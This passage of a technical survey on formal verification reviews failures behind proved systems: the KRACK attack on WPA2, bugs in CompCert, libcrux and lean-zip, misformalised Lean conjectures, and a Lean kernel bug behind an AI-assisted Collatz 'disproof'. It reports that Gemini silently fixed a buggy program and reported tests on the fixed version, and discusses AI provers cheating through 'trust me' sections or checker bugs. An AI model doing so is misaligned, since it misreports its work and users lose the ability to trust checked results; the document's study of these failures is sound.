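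WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a *keystream*, a string of bits that depends on the session key and the packet number. The phone resets the packet number to its initial value whenever it installs a key. An attacker within radio range gets between the phone and the access point and blocks the fourth message. The access point receives no reply to its third message, so it sends that message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key, resets the packet number and reuses earlier keystreams.

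Suppose that two packets, P₁ and P₂, meet the same keystream S. Writing ⊕ for the operation that combines them bit by bit, the attacker can intercept C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S, and calculate

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The keystream cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess the content of one packet can read the other without learning the key. With some of WPA2's encryption methods, the attacker can also forge packets. Radio noise that destroys the fourth message can cause the same reuse with no attacker present.

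None of this contradicts a theorem. The session key remains secret, as He and colleagues proved, and the attacker cannot forge handshake messages. In their paper, they even claim that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", and resending a lost message does leave the key secret. But the proof did not model the installation of the key, so it did not limit how often a device installs it. The proof about encryption assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. According to Green, people examined the two components in isolation, and apparently nobody looked closely at the combination.

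*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* examines whether such attacks violate the required security properties or show that those properties are insufficient. For KRACK and the 2005 proof, the properties were insufficient, because users wanted their traffic to stay private and the theorem was about the key. This was a misformalisation, unlike the Needham–Schroeder case, where the proof assumed honest users and that assumption later stopped holding.

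This difference affects how someone might have caught each problem in time. A reader of the 1989 paper could have seen on its second page that it excluded untrustworthy principals, and asked whether that still suited the network. Checking the handshake proof's stated assumptions would not have helped in the same way, because its model left out key installation. A reader could have found that gap by trying to join the two WPA2 proofs and looking for a result that guarantees fresh packet numbers.

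### Attacker models as assumptions

A security theorem usually has the form "for every attacker with these abilities, the property holds". The list of abilities is the *attacker model*. It works as a domain assumption, because the theorem doesn't cover attackers who can do anything else. A theorem about a stronger attacker also covers weaker ones, so analysts can remove an assumption by giving the attacker another ability and proving the result again.

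Some abilities, such as breaking encryption, are hard to grant to the attacker in a security proof. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that analysts treat encryption as perfect because no protocol could be secure without it, and because they are looking for attacks that bypass encryption. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) replaced this idealisation with real cryptography and proved Lowe's repaired protocol secure again. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) relaxed it in a different way, by letting the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers.

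| Analysis | What the attacker can do | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Burrows and colleagues, Needham–Schroeder | Interfere with messages from outside | Honest participants, sound encryption, no leaked secrets |
| Lowe, repaired protocol | Also take part as an ordinary user | Perfect encryption, honest users' keys stay secret |
| Backes and colleagues, repaired protocol | Also attack the cryptography itself | The mathematical problems behind the cryptography are hard |
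| Cremers and colleagues, WPA2 with patches | Control the network, learn some master keys, exploit repeated packet numbers | Encryption is otherwise perfect, devices follow the design |

A stronger attacker model can also expose mistakes in suggested changes to a protocol. Burrows and colleagues had used their logic to suggest simplifying another protocol, Otway–Rees, by sending one nonce unencrypted. Paulson's *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (1998) reports an attack on this variant, which he discovered while trying to prove guarantees for protocols of this kind against an active attacker. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd had found an attack on the variant earlier.

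### Where the failures went

Analysts now routinely assume an attacker who controls the whole network and may hold some legitimate keys. Much of the search for attacks is automated. Tamarin, which Cremers and colleagues used, searches for a run of the protocol that violates the desired property. If it can rule out every such run, it produces a proof that the property holds.

Researchers also began to analyse protocols before their release, the main example being TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that protects most web traffic. Its designers published drafts for about four years, and academics tried to prove each one secure or break it as it appeared. In 2016 a team that included Cremers found that a proposed way for clients to log in would have let an attacker impersonate a client, and the designers changed it before the standard was final. Wi-Fi standards, by contrast, were written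 in private meetings, and Green complains that outsiders struggled even to obtain the documents. Cremers and colleagues add that WPA2 is much harder to analyse than TLS 1.3, because several of its mechanisms share the same counters and the standard is more than 3,000 pages long.

Early analysis of TLS 1.3 left at least one hidden assumption in place. Two devices that already share a key can use it instead of the usual certificates, and proofs for this mode had assumed that one device always acts as the client and the other as the server. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that if a device plays both roles with the same key, an attacker can reflect its messages back to it, so that it connects to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. The attack works because the messages do not explicitly state which device is the client and which is the server, an omission much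 like the one Lowe repaired in 1995.

There is no good count of broken protocols from before and after these changes, so it is hard to say whether failures became rarer. TLS 1.3 suggests that early analysis catches some failures while they are still easy to fix. The record of WPA2 after KRACK is better evidence that failures move to other parts of a protocol or its code. The body responsible for the Wi-Fi standard adopted a countermeasure, and Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it by combining handshake messages with those that let a device sleep to save power. Their attack made the victim install a new group key, which protects broadcasts to all devices, and then reinstall the old one. They found two further handshakes with the same weakness. They also found mistakes in manufacturers' patches. Some access points, for example, accepted a replayed fourth handshake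 message, so an attacker did not need to get between the two devices.

Until 2020, the only arguments that the patches worked were informal. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to show KRACK. Using Tamarin, they found the attacks when the model had no countermeasures, and proved that a suitable set of countermeasures keeps the session and group keys secret and ensures that the handshake correctly identifies both sides. The proof covers only the design, so a router is still open to attack if its programmers made one of the mistakes that Vanhoef and Piessens found. Green therefore wants machine-checked proofs that extend to the source code. *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (As It Is)* partly does this for an earlier version of TLS, with a proof about a working program that includes many of the options real websites use.

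## Bugs found in formally verified software

Since the mid-2000s, research teams have written machine-checked proofs about working programs, including a compiler, an operating system kernel and several cryptographic libraries. Other people have tested, attacked or audited some of these programs, and the bugs they found show which assumptions behind a software proof tend to fail.

### CompCert and ordinary compilers

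CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language, developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France. It comes with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the source program does. A compiler without such a proof can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that should give the same result whichever compiler translates them. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, most of them in two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM:

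| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (makes the program faster) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (produces machine code) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

CompCert also had bugs, the first of which involved the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but CompCert treated −1 as a very large unsigned number and got false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more arose because the proof's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, though the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. There were also a handful of crashes.

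Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, but found some in the middle end of every other compiler they tested. Partly in response to their bug reports, Leroy extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs, despite about six years of processor time spent looking for them.

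The Csmith results are unusually good evidence because all the compilers were given the same kind of test. The totals are still hard to compare, since GCC and LLVM are much larger and perform many more optimisations, so the locations of the bugs are more informative than their number. Csmith also left out parts of C, such as floating-point numbers, and could not find bugs there.

### Three distributed systems

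A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in "An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017). They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

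None of the 16 bugs was in a proved protocol. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The other five were in specifications and verification tools. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but its implementation used UDP, an internet protocol that allows duplicates. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once, so a program that repeated requests could have passed verification, although the actual program avoided repeating them. One of the tool bugs could make a crash of the prover look like a successful proof.

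Fonseca and colleagues also looked at bug reports for similar unverified systems, and these did include mistakes in the protocols. They then built a testing toolkit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed it after finding those bugs, so this figure doesn't show how many new ones it would catch.

### Attacks on a military helicopter

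From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Unlike random tests and code review, the programme involved an adversary, a red team of professional hackers who attacked vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt the vehicles' software with formal methods.

The main test was on Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved parts of its software onto seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel separates programs into partitions and controls what passes between them. In the summer of 2015, the red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with access to a partition that ran unverified camera software. According to Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme at DARPA, the red team could not break out of the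 partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation. Before the move to seL4, they had been able to take it over easily.

This test targets almost exactly what the proof covers, because the attackers began inside an untrusted program and had to defeat the separation. But besides changing the kernel, engineers redesigned how the components communicate and wrote new code with tools that exclude common errors, so we can't tell from the result how much the proof itself contributed. The result also comes from a single team with six weeks.

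### HACL* and libcrux

Cryptographic code suits verification well because the programs are fairly short and published standards define what they must compute. HACL*, a library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, has proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's record over nine years. Its 245,000 lines of F* generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, and the tools add 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users reported were in this unverified code, for example in the part that handles the order in which a processor stores bytes. Twice, the developers found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs.

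The unverified C makes up just over 1% of the generated code, so even without exact counts, it must have far more bugs per line than the verified code. However, Bhargavan helped develop the library, and his account does not list the bugs.

Bhargavan was also chief research scientist at Cryspen, the company that developed a newer library, libcrux, in Rust. Its algorithms include two American standards for cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signing messages. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, where the developers prove that it agrees with a specification of the standard. They can also *admit* a module, which means F* accepts its proofs without checking them.

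*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages. Nine are in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi first described most of them on the blog of his company, Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography.

The nine bugs vary widely in importance. One, a mistake about byte order, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another came to light in November 2025. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts how the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda got different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two computers. Libcrux's unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack gave wrong results, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025). Bhargavan writes that he introduced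 the bug himself and that the machines he tested on never ran that code.

In principle, the most serious of the nine bugs was in hpke-rs. The library counted messages with a 32-bit number and derived each message's nonce from the count. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated. Repeated nonces can let an attacker read or forge messages, much as in the attack on WPA2. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026) rates the bug critical, at 9.3 out of 10, but RustSec notes that it affects only applications that encrypt a very large number of messages in one session.

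Two bugs were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes one of them. At the standard's smallest settings, the numbers in a signature must stay below 130,994, but the code compared them with 262,066. The signature format cannot express a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail.

Other findings are minor, so the total of thirteen is a poor measure of the danger. One bug reduced the number of possible Ed25519 signing keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which Symbolic Software itself considers still secure. Another finding is that libcrux accepts two forms of each ECDSA signature. This matters in Bitcoin, but the ECDSA standard allows both.

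### A wrong constant and an unchecked proof

The four errors on the verified side are more important for judging proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* sets out three of them. (CE Labs is a company that took over Cryspen's cryptographic libraries in June 2026.)

The first is in the specification of ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round a division by N by adding N/2 and then dropping the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so the correct formula is

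⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The specification in libcrux had

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and whoever wrote the file used it for both operations. The results can be far off:

| d | x | Correct value | Value in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
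| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, and on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs when d is 11. Symbolic Software incorrectly writes that they disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses.

The Rust program had the correct formula, so it didn't meet its incorrect specification, and no sound proof could have shown that it did. The mismatch went unnoticed because the build files admitted the module that would have connected the two. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed and led the developers to the error, although Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. A wrong specification is harder to detect when the program contains the same mistake. This may have happened in the two HACL* cases, where the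 developers had to change the code as well.

The second error is a false lemma, a smaller statement used inside a larger proof. A function in libcrux reads 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes, so its results range from 0 to 4095. The lemma stated that every result fits in one bit, and so is 0 or 1. A developer had apparently copied this bound from the function that reads 1-bit numbers. Judging by its title, "deserialize_10/12: remove admit", the change that introduced the error was meant to replace an unproved claim with a proof.

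F* would have rejected this lemma if it had checked it. But the module was on a list of slow modules that the build files accepted without proof by default. In that mode, the script that should have proved the lemma also accepted everything without attempting a proof. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on full checking. The project's table of verification results listed the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

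A third error was in the specification of ML-KEM encryption, which left out a conversion step and so added numbers in two incompatible representations. Here too the Rust code was correct, and the proof that should have compared it with the specification was never checked.

Symbolic Software reported the fourth error on 19 February 2026. A definition used in the ML-DSA proofs multiplied x by itself instead of by y. The developers had hidden this definition from the verifier, F*, and supplied *axioms*, statements that F* accepts without proof. The axioms describe ordinary multiplication, so they contradict the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on them has an unsound foundation. This is logically correct, since anything follows from a contradiction. But the practical damage is probably smaller than its post suggests, because a proof that uses the axioms without relying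 on the hidden definition would remain valid after someone corrected the definition.

None of the four errors changed what libcrux computed, but they did remove reasons for believing that it computed the right thing.

### What the developers said, and when

The developers' best-known statement is Bhargavan's "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". It's easy to read this as a denial of the four errors, but the order of events rules that out:

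| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Bhargavan adds the ML-KEM specification, including two of the errors |
| November 2025 | Valsorda reports that libcrux gives different results on different computers |
| 3–4 February 2026 | Symbolic Software submits fixes for four bugs in unverified code |
| 5 February | It publishes these findings, along with the first version of Kobeissi's paper |
| 12 February | Bhargavan publishes his statement |
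| 12 February | Symbolic Software replies with the first three errors in specifications and proofs |
| 17–19 February | It adds the two bugs in ML-DSA's signature check and the multiplication error |
| 4 March | The developers fix the two signature bugs and credit the person who found them |

When Bhargavan wrote the sentence, the published findings were all about unverified code. Whether it remained true after that day depends on what "verified code" means. None of the thirteen findings contradicts it if the term means Rust code whose proofs F* has checked, but the false lemma does if the term includes everything the project's documentation listed as verified. Bhargavan counted specification errors among the bugs in HACL*, and by that standard libcrux had such bugs too.

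Bhargavan also writes that any change to the code "must reverify all the code before being merged". If Symbolic Software's search was accurate, this was not the case, because the automated checks skipped the slow modules.

In the essay, he also concedes that not all of libcrux is verified yet, that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that the library is an early release. He lists hax, F* and the Rust compiler among the things that still need careful review and testing, and says the company has begun revising its documentation to make the limits clearer. Symbolic Software had complained that Cryspen advertised "the highest level of assurance", and the essay's claims are much more cautious.

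Cryspen has not responded to the specification errors on its blog. According to the blog's index, later posts cover new tools, new staff, a research grant and the company's change of name to pereq. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) says that Bhargavan stayed to lead the work on verification tools, while Franziskus Kiefer took charge of the new company.

The two sides also disagree about how the reports were handled. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) alleges that the developers closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then applied the same fixes without credit. It also says the developers called the disclosures irresponsible and complained that they had no time to respond. The severity ratings differ too. The developers' advisory for the February fixes to libcrux, in GCVE's *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26*, gives a rating of "low", whereas Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234*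 gives a score of 8.7 out of 10 for bugs fixed in the same library. Both sides have a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. That is a reason for caution about how it describes the bugs, but anyone can check the constant 1664 against the standard.

### When the proof is about a translation

Even with a correct specification and a fully checked proof, libcrux's guarantees depend on the assumption that hax's translation behaves the same as the original Rust code. F* checks the translation, but computers run the Rust. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrates differences between the two with five small programs. Each one compiles, passes ordinary tests and goes through hax without a warning.

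In one program, numbers can grow too large for the space allotted to them. In hax's translation, such an overflow stops the program. Rust also stops the program during testing, but by default the released version continues with a wrong number. A proof about the translation therefore doesn't cover the released program's behavior if other code supplies an input outside the permitted range.

Another program uses a command that makes F* assume a statement without proof. The program sets a bit that it should clear, then makes F* assume that the bit is clear. Because this creates a contradiction, F* will accept any claim about the rest of the function. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F* fully accepted three of the five programs, including these two.

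Kobeissi wrote these programs to show what hax could let through, so they are not evidence of what it did let through in libcrux. The second one also requires a developer to write down a false assumption, which a reviewer could search for. Symbolic Software itself accepts that hax verifies what it claims to for simple functions with fixed-length loops, which make up a good deal of cryptographic code.

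Some of the gaps come from the stage of compilation at which hax reads the program. Symbolic Software argued that closing them would require reading the program at a later stage, as a tool called Aeneas does. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) reports that the developers were already merging Aeneas into hax in April 2026. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) describes the next major release, which can use Aeneas to translate Rust into Lean without the old translation engine. The developers do not present this change as a response to the criticism, and it does not address errors in a specification.

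### "Verification theatre" and Amazon's library

Kobeissi uses the term *verification theatre* for a gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified. He calls the line between code with checked proofs and code that people simply trust the *verification boundary*, and sorts the ways it can fail into five types. The bugs in libcrux illustrate several different mechanisms, whatever names one gives them:

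- Unverified code next to the proved part is wrong, as in the substitute for a missing instruction.
- The specification differs from the standard, as with the constant 1664.
- Nobody runs the proof, as with the 12-bit lemma.
- The proof rests on a false axiom, as with multiplication.

He also compares libcrux with the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services, parts of which have formal proofs. All the same types of failure occur in both, but the projects differ in how systematically they document what the proofs cover, whether they run the proofs automatically when the code changes, and how clearly they tell users about the limits. Amazon's public repository of proofs, for instance, lists the verified functions with caveats, such as that a proof covers only inputs of certain lengths.

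This comparison suggests that such failures are inherent in formal verification, but how long they last depends on ordinary engineering. The false lemma was in libcrux for almost eleven months, though a single full run of the proofs could have exposed it. Rechecking Chapar's proof, however, would not have revealed its missing rule about duplicate messages.

The charge of theatre is strongest where the documentation was wrong. It is weaker for some of the other cases in Symbolic Software's total of sixteen bugs in six projects. One is Bertie, a small program that implements TLS 1.3. Researchers had studied its handshake formally, but it accepted any certificate, so a user could not tell which server was at the other end. This bug makes Bertie unsafe to use as it stands and shows that the proofs were narrow in scope. The proofs would be misleading only if someone had claimed they proved the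 connection secure.

### How verified code compares with ordinary code

In these records, when a proof covers a piece of code and a tool has actually checked the proof, outsiders have found very few errors of the kind it excludes. CompCert's middle end is the clearest example, because the same tests found well over a hundred middle-end bugs in GCC and LLVM. The distributed systems and HACL* also fit this pattern, but the comparison with ordinary code is looser for the distributed systems and missing for HACL*.

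The remaining bugs are mostly in the trusted base, and often in a small part of it. This helps testers and reviewers know where to look, but it can do harm if people become less careful about the rest. In hpke-rs, replacing one addition with a checked addition, a standard precaution, would have prevented repeated nonces.

These findings don't support a general rate, such as "verified software has a tenth of the bugs". Verified programs tend to be small, and their authors are often specialists who would write careful code anyway. The bug counts also partly reflect where auditors expected to find bugs, since Kobeissi and Fonseca et al. both concentrated on the boundary of the proofs. And the studies don't compare verification with a second team spending the same money on testing and review alone, which is the comparison someone choosing between the two methods would want.

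Testing can also miss a misreading of the specification. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, bshastry compared several implementations of ML-KEM on about 181 million inputs and found no disagreement, but warns that this does not make them correct. *Cross checking post quantum kem part 3* points out that if every library misreads a sentence of the standard in the same way, they all agree and the test passes. Csmith has the same weakness. Proofs and tests can make up for each other's gaps, because a test on a real machine needs no model of the processor, and a proof covers inputs that nobody thought to try.

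Proofs can also be extended to cover parts of a system that previously had to be trusted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports AI-written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for the software library behind Signal. Its 6.5 million lines of proof depend on specifications and a model of the processor, about 26,000 lines in total, which people still have to trust. A team could read all of those lines but still miss an error like the constant 1664, which takes up only one.

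## AI-written proofs that a computer has checked

AI systems now write many of the proofs that proof assistants check, and some of these are far too long for anyone to read. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company Trail of Bits puts its length at 13 million lines in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Confidence in such a proof has to come from the kernel that checked it and from the statement it proves. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) express a common view in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* when they write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof.

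*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are too confident that formal work is "slopless", meaning free of the careless errors common in AI output. The writers are proof engineers who expect AI-written proofs to be useful, but they describe several ways the checker can accept a proof even though the program doesn't do what its user wanted.

### How formal work can be sloppy

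A misformalised definition can make a theorem trivial. The post's example is a translation from Python into Lean, with a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. If the proof assumes that the program finishes, it doesn't cover programs that run forever. A simpler case comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But in Lean, the zeros beyond a polynomial's highest power also count as coefficients, and zero is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true.

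An AI may also replace the program with an easier one. The writers gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked for tests. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. An AI that has to restate a program in Lean before proving anything about it could do the same, although this example involved no proof. The proof would then depend on the false assumption that the two programs behave alike. One of the writers dealt with this problem for GossipSub, a messaging protocol, by running the real program and its formal model on the same tests. A reader of the post suggested avoiding the translation by writing the program in Lean from the start.

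A proof also assumes that the layers below the model, such as the compiler and the chip, work correctly. RowHammer, an attack that changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, works against programs whose proofs treat memory as reliable. Engineers can add the chip to the model, but this makes the statement being proved longer, and somebody has to review the additions.

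A checked proof can also fail the user by relying on axioms they didn't want. The post warns that an AI might use the axiom of choice, which lets a proof assert that something exists without showing how to calculate it. This is a problem if the user wanted to extract an algorithm from the proof. It matters less when the program already exists, because using the axiom in a proof about the program doesn't affect how it runs. A more worrying example is the proof assistant ACL2, which lets users open a "trust me" section where they take responsibility for soundness. The post uses one to prove that 1 + 1 = 3 by changing what "plus" means. A colleague would probably notice this, but the post assumes that the code comes from an AI that tends to cheat.

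Finally, the checker may have a bug that lets someone prove False, and therefore anything else. When the post appeared, the public issue tracker for the proof assistant Agda listed 83 reports of such bugs, nine of them still open. One reader replied that they knew of no holes in Lean's kernel, but one was found six months later.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Contributors have repaired 291 misformalisations:

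| What went wrong | Repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed or omitted part of the statement | 140 | A missing condition |
| Lean's types or operations differ from ordinary usage | 103 | The odd coefficients above |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | The claim is only about large numbers |
| The statement changed as people repeated it in print | 15 | Erdős problem 918 |
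| Lean read the formula differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| The source contained a mathematical mistake | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

In 252 of these cases, or 87%, the original statement was accurate and complete, and the error came from the translation.

Problem 918, one of the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, shows how a single symbol can make a problem easy. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points with some pairs joined. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours that lets every two joined points have different colours. Let ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ be the three smallest infinite sizes. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which any ℵ₁ points need at most ℵ₀ colours among themselves. One of Erdős's own papers leaves out "at most", and a draft Lean version required exactly ℵ₀. No such graph can exist,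 for a simple reason:

1. Take any ℵ₁ points of the graph and colour them with ℵ₀ colours.
2. There are more points than colours, so some colour covers ℵ₁ points.
3. No two points of that colour are joined, so among themselves they need only one colour.
4. The draft requires any ℵ₁ points to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, which is a contradiction.

This argument does not settle the intended problem, because one colour is "at most ℵ₀". AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, helped expose the mistake by finding a trivial solution to the draft.

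An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Of these, seven were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and only three were too weak. But even a small share of weak statements can seriously distort what an AI appears to have achieved, because it will solve nearly all of them. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 open problems are too easy as stated, and that the AI can solve 1% of the others. It will then return about 30 solutions to the wrong problems and 10 real ones. This fits the maintainers' report that inspecting AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs mainly turns up misformalisations. They therefore examine any claimed solution of an open problem by hand.

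Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which *Formal Conjectures* counts as nine problems. The proofs are valid, but they don't all clearly solve the problems Erdős posed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the system had unambiguously solved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". For another, the system had settled two of the three parts, and for the last, only a variant.

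Their own benchmark, built for the research group Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures. They took 50 from Formal Conjectures and generated the other 18 with an automatic translator. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked each of the 18 against the original. Where Formal Conjectures offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. A single expert can review a list of 68 statements but would struggle with 7,559. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 within the budget.

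### lean-zip: a program written and proved by AI agents

A proof can have the right statement and still leave out layers that the program depends on. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the widely used zlib compression format, along with proofs about it. They wrote the program in Lean, as the reader of the January post suggested. One of the main theorems is that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

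decompress(compress(d)) = d

Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, give a later version that lets the user choose the size limit. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, so it does not cover a malicious file from another source. The theorem would also be true of a program that left all data unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression method.

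In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan asked a Claude agent to attack the program, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program vast numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs they found no memory errors in the Lean code, but they did find two bugs outside the proofs:

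- The part that reads archive files had no theorems and believed whatever size a file claimed. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could reserve too little memory. For an array of n bytes it reserves 24 + n, but the computer's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and may then write far more data than fits.

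The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. As in libcrux, both bugs were just outside the proved code.

The absence of memory errors in the Lean code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most such errors in any ordinary program, verified or not. The theorem is about getting the right data back, which a tool that looks for crashes hardly tests. Gopinathan also reports no comparison with an unverified compression program in Lean.

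### The Collatz "disproof"

According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a checker for Lean, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and the new features introduced some soundness bugs.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove this for nearly a century. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reduced the proof to a short proof of False.

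*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the bug concerns *inductive types*, which define data by the ways of building it. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. To process a nested type, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the parameter contained. A malformed expression in that parameter could lead to a proof of False.

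Lean normally checks such parameters before they reach the kernel. The attack therefore needs a *metaprogram*, code that runs while Lean is building the proof and can send definitions to the kernel directly. The fix makes the kernel check the parameters itself. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report, and Lean FRO's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), date the fixed release to the same day, 28 July. Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), conflicts with those notes, stating that no stable release had the fix by 2 August. Brossard used the bug to prove that 0 = 1, with no extra axioms and with all of the kernel's checks turned on.

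Nanoda failed for a different reason. It checked the parameter that the official kernel ignored, but a bug in how it handled *projections* (expressions that pick out one field of a structured value) made it wrongly accept the expression hidden from the official kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's latest version no longer had it, but the Collatz proof got past a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

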